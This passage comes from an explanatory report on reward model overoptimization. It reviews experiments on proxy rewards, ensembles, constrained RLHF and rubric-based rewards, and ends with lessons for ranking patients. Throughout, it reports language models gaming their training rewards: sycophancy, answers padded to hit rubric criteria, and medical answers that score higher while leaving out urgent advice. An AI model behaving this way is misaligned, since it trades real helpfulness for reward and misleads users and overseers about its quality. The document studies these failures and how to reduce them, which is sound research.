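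The failure is better documented than its cause. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, said only that each change "may have played a part", and published no experiment that separated their effects. Its tests of the individual changes didn't measure sycophancy, so they can't rule out that one change, which might have been the thumbs signal, caused the problem alone. Finding out would require training otherwise identical models with and without each signal and measuring sycophancy in all of them.

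## Controlled experiments: training AI models on combined rewards

Researchers can use smaller models to run the kind of experiment that OpenAI did not publish. They train several copies of a language model that differ only in the reward, save each copy at intervals, and score every saved version on a reference measure that training did not use. They can then see when a composite stops tracking the reference measure as optimization pressure increases. In the earlier experiments, the reward came from a *reward model*, a model trained to predict which of two answers a person would prefer.

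### Rising proxy, falling reference

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* measured this first. Collecting enough human ratings would have been too expensive, so the researchers used a large "gold" reward model instead. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers, trained smaller proxy reward models on most of these labels, and then optimised a language model against each proxy using two methods. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks the one with the highest score. Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself, as in the training process OpenAI described for GPT-4o.

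With both methods, the proxy score kept rising while the gold score peaked and then fell. Let d be the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's answers have moved from those of the original model. The gain in gold score followed these curves:

best-of-n: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the reward model. In best-of-n sampling, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β), where the gain is α²/(4β). If α stays the same, halving β doubles both that distance and the gain. Larger reward models and more training data improved the gold score. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using results for n up to 1,000, then checked it in a new experiment with n up to 60,000.

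Independent, normally distributed noise would slow the gold score's rise but never reverse it, so the fall must also involve another kind of Goodhart failure or an error with thicker tails.

The researchers also tested a penalty on KL divergence, which is related to the penalty Laidlaw and colleagues recommend. It acted like stopping training early and did not improve the gold score at a given distance, though they warn that this result may depend on their settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits training methods that have no separate reward model. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), the original study did not identify an explicit law for the amount of preference data.

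### Stopping each component at its own point

The components of a composite may stop being useful at different points. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* by training GPT-2, a small language model, to write the next line of a conversation. One component of the reward scored how closely the line's wording matched a human reply, and the other scored whether it had the same intent, such as asking a question. Their reference measure averaged other metrics of the text's quality and variety.

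When the researchers trained on either component alone, the reference score rose and then fell. They then fitted a surface to the results to estimate which pair of component values gave the highest reference score. This pair differed from the values at which the score peaked when they trained on each component separately. They attribute the difference to correlation between the components, since changing one also changes the other. This explanation is plausible but untested, because the experiment did not vary the correlation.

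A reward with fixed positive weights keeps paying for more of a component after it has stopped being useful. Moskovitz and colleagues therefore gave each component a threshold and trained the model to stay as close as possible to the original while meeting every threshold exactly. In symbols, let vᵢ be the average value of component i, θᵢ its threshold and ξᵢ its weight. Training adjusts the model to increase

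−KL + ξ₁(v₁ − θ₁) + ξ₂(v₂ − θ₂)

and at the same time adjusts the weights in the opposite direction. While a component is below its threshold, its weight rises and training pushes the component up. Once it passes the threshold, the weight starts to fall. If the component stays too high, the weight becomes negative and training pushes the component back down.

This method gave a better reference score than fixed weights, and its results were more stable when the researchers trained three times as long. Thresholds 10% higher or lower did worse, as did thresholds estimated for each component separately. But finding the thresholds requires the reference measure, which a proxy is supposed to replace. The researchers made the search more efficient by doing it during a single training run, though they tested only two components on one task.

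*Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) describes another constrained method, which maximises one objective while keeping others above minimum values. These minimums do not stop training from over-optimising the main objective.

### Averaging several reward models

Another approach is to combine several reward models that are all meant to measure the same thing. Coste et al. (2024), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, reported that combining them cautiously always reduced overoptimisation in reinforcement learning, and that adding a small KL penalty prevented it. They used synthetic preference labels. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found a smaller benefit with human preferences.

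The researchers pretrained five models from different random starting points and fine-tuned each five times, which gave 25 reward models for every task and model size. These had almost the same accuracy on ordinary test data, but they often disagreed about which answer was best when the researchers used them to select answers. Averaging five models with different pretraining helped. Reddit post summaries chosen by this ensemble beat the original model's 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for an ensemble whose members shared their pretraining and 85.3% for a single reward model.

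The scores in these comparisons came from a larger reward model trained on the same preference data. In reinforcement learning, scores from a separate evaluator not trained on that data showed more overoptimisation. The larger model probably shared some of the ensemble's errors, which is the problem with any held-out outcome that resembles the target.

The ensemble could not remove errors that all its members made. In a dialogue task, about 8% of the answers in the preference data contained lists, but after training on the ensemble's reward, about half the model's answers did. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length. When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and contained fewer numbers, which reduced the opportunities for error. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that training moved the answers so far from the preference data that all the reward models extrapolated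 in the same wrong way. Averaging left the shared error in place, as the shared-error formula predicts, but here training also made that error larger.

*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports the same failure, using known answers rather than another model as the reference. A group of models evaluated solutions to school mathematics problems. The group's reward was smoother than a single evaluator's, but with extended training it kept rising while the share of correct answers fell.

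### Rubrics as rewards

A rubric divides quality into separate criteria, so it resembles the composites discussed elsewhere in this report more than an ensemble does. Developers prepare a list of criteria for each prompt, and a language model acting as a judge checks whether an answer meets each one. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used lists of 7 to 20 criteria. In one version, the reward was the weighted share of criteria that the answer met, with weights set by hand: 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding a known pitfall. In another, the judge used the whole rubric to give the answer a single score from 1 to 10.

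The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open language model, and tested it on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians. The table gives results from an experiment that used some HealthBench prompts for training and others for testing. The judge gave one overall score in all three rubric versions.

| What the judge had when scoring an answer | HealthBench score |
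|---|---|
| The answer alone | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric written by people | 34.8% |
| A rubric written by a model from a reference answer | 35.9% |

A rubric alone produced the same gain as a reference answer alone. The single score guided by a rubric also did best overall in the main experiments, ahead of the weighted sum. The results are therefore better evidence for giving a judge a list of things to consider than for adding up the items.

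The test also resembles the training, because HealthBench scores answers with rubrics and, in the main experiments, GPT-4o-mini was the judge during both training and testing. GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, was a more independent check. There, the rubric-guided score beat an unguided score by up to 7% in relative terms, compared with 31% on HealthBench. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) reports that combining rubric rewards with automatic checks of known answers has outperformed either alone.

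The weighted sum can rank an answer that fails an essential criterion above one that meets it. Suppose the rubric for a question about chest pain has one essential criterion, telling the person to call an ambulance, and five optional ones. One optional criterion is saying that the symptoms are urgent, and the other four concern follow-up advice such as diet. With the weights above, an answer that meets all five optional criteria but never mentions an ambulance scores 1.5/2.5 = 0.60, while an answer that says only "this is urgent, call an ambulance" scores 1.3/2.5 = 0.52.

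### Meeting the criteria without answering better

In 2026 several groups measured whether models learn to exploit rubrics during training. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues distinguish the judge's errors from omissions in the rubric. They trained a version of Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions, using either a weak or a strong judge, and had three leading models recheck the results.

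On medical questions, the proportion of newly credited criteria that all three models rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training with the weak judge, but stayed between 15% and 21% with the strong judge. The most common error was crediting a two-part criterion when the answer met only one part. Developers can reduce such errors by splitting these criteria or using a stronger judge.

Using a stronger judge did not fix the omissions. After medical training with the strong judge, the three models chose the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but chose the original model's answers on 78.4% when they did not. On scales from 1 to 7, completeness improved by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

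Mahmoud and colleagues trace this to what the rubrics contained. About 90% of the weight went to including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 9% to being correct or avoiding something. Listing what a good answer should mention is easier than listing every way it could mislead. The evidence for this explanation is correlational, and they trained only one model in each condition. Still, the rubric looks deficient in the personnel psychologists' sense, because it leaves out criteria that matter, and measuring the existing criteria better would not add them.

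A held-out benchmark would not have revealed the problem. The model trained with the strong judge was still improving on HealthBench at the end of training. HealthBench has its own criteria, but about three-quarters of their weight also depends on whether a response includes particular content.

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tried to make rubrics harder to exploit by removing a random 30% or 50% of the criteria from the reward at each training step, so that a model cannot rely on the same trick every time. Near-duplicate criteria weaken this protection, so the researchers also tried removing similar criteria together. If three criteria repeat one requirement and each has an independent 50% chance of removal, all three disappear only 12.5% of the time, compared with 50% if they are removed as a block.

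The researchers trained Qwen3-8B and scored it on the hardest part of HealthBench with both the judge used in training and a stronger one. With the full rubric, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. Averaged over steps 400 to 600, the stronger judge's score was 28.2% with the full rubric and 30.1% with half the criteria removed. The difference was larger on science questions, where the scores were 50.4% with the full rubric and 57.4% with half the criteria removed. The peak scores were much closer, at 31.2% and 31.5% on medicine and 67.5% and 69.8% on science. A developer who can check with the stronger judge and stop at the peak would therefore get much of the benefit without removing criteria. The stronger judge also used rubrics, so it could detect criteria credited in error but was unlikely to detect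 problems the rubrics didn't cover.

### Changing only how the criteria combine

The most informative experiment, *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics, keeping the criteria fixed while changing the rule for combining them. It measured coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the ordinary HealthBench score, which resembles the training reward. Appropriateness uses separate criteria that physicians agreed on and that training did not use, such as whether an answer clearly states an emergency referral. A language model applied both sets of criteria.

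| Reward used in training | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum with different weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Weighted sum with half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria in groups, each all-or-nothing | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups with failure clauses | 36.8 | 35.0 |

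Training on the weighted sum raised coverage by more than five points and cut appropriateness by more than half. Given only the message "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote almost 11,000 characters and met neither of the physicians' criteria for that case. Two judges that saw no rubric also preferred the original model's medical answers in 66% and 94% of comparisons.

Changing the weights made no real difference, and shorter answers were hardly more appropriate. Changing the rule for combining the criteria recovered between a third and two-fifths of the loss. In the grouped version, an answer earns a group's weight only if it meets every criterion in that group. Suppose that, in the chest pain example, the ambulance and the urgency form one group and the follow-up advice forms another. The score of the answer without an ambulance then falls from 0.60 to 0.48, while the short answer's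 score stays at 0.52. The last version in the table adds a failure condition to each group, such as delaying urgent care, which cancels the group's credit whatever else the answer contains.

Grouping the criteria only reduces the problem, because the group scores are still added together. One more optional criterion about follow-up would again give the answer without an ambulance the higher score, by 0.54 to 0.46. None of the rewards in the table kept appropriateness at the original model's level, but a model trained to imitate example answers from the same collection of rubric data reached 66.3, which suggests that the medical material did not cause the decline.

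The researchers also found that they could detect the problem before training by editing the original model's answers to 300 medical cases and recording how the reward changed. Under the weighted sum, naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. Rewording an answer without changing its meaning changed the reward by about one point. When the same criteria were grouped, naming an item without discussing it no longer raised the reward.

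In creative and other writing, however, appropriateness rose by 16 points after training on the weighted sum, and both judges almost always preferred the trained model. The researchers do not know why, but suggest that these models may have worked new material into the text instead of appending it. *RubricArmor* (2026) proposes repairing faulty rubrics before training. This could be combined with methods that act during training, such as dropout.

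### What carries over to decisions about people

Reinforcement learning optimizes a target much harder than ranking patients does. The medical training in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* ran for 300 steps and updated the model after each one. Each step scored 8 answers to each of 64 prompts, for a total of 153,600 answers. A fall as steep as the one in appropriateness would therefore be surprising in a hospital that ranks its patients once a year.

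Best-of-n sampling is closer to selecting patients than reinforcement learning is, because it chooses from answers that already exist. Enrolling the top 3% of patients is about as selective as picking the best of 33 answers. Eisenstein and colleagues tested best-of-n with up to 64 answers and found that combining reward models improved the choice. They saw the reference score decline in reinforcement learning, which moved the model much further from its starting point. Social media ranking is somewhere between the two methods, since publishers can change what they post to suit the formula, as they did at Facebook.

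The reference measures are also weaker than those in a clinical trial. In most of these experiments the reference is another model or a set of automatic metrics, and nobody tracked whether people who acted on the answers fared better. The results can depend heavily on which model is the judge. On science questions in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, one judge preferred the original model in 1% of comparisons and the other in 90%. The medical result is more convincing because the two judges agreed with each other and with the physicians' criteria.

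However, a weighted sum works the same way for patients as for answers, and so does the editing test. A hospital could take real patient records, remove a serious diagnosis from some, add a few routine appointments to others, and measure how far each change moves the patient's rank. If the index adds up items from insurance claims, a nurse's overall assessment of a random sample of patients would be a better held-out outcome than another count from the same claims.
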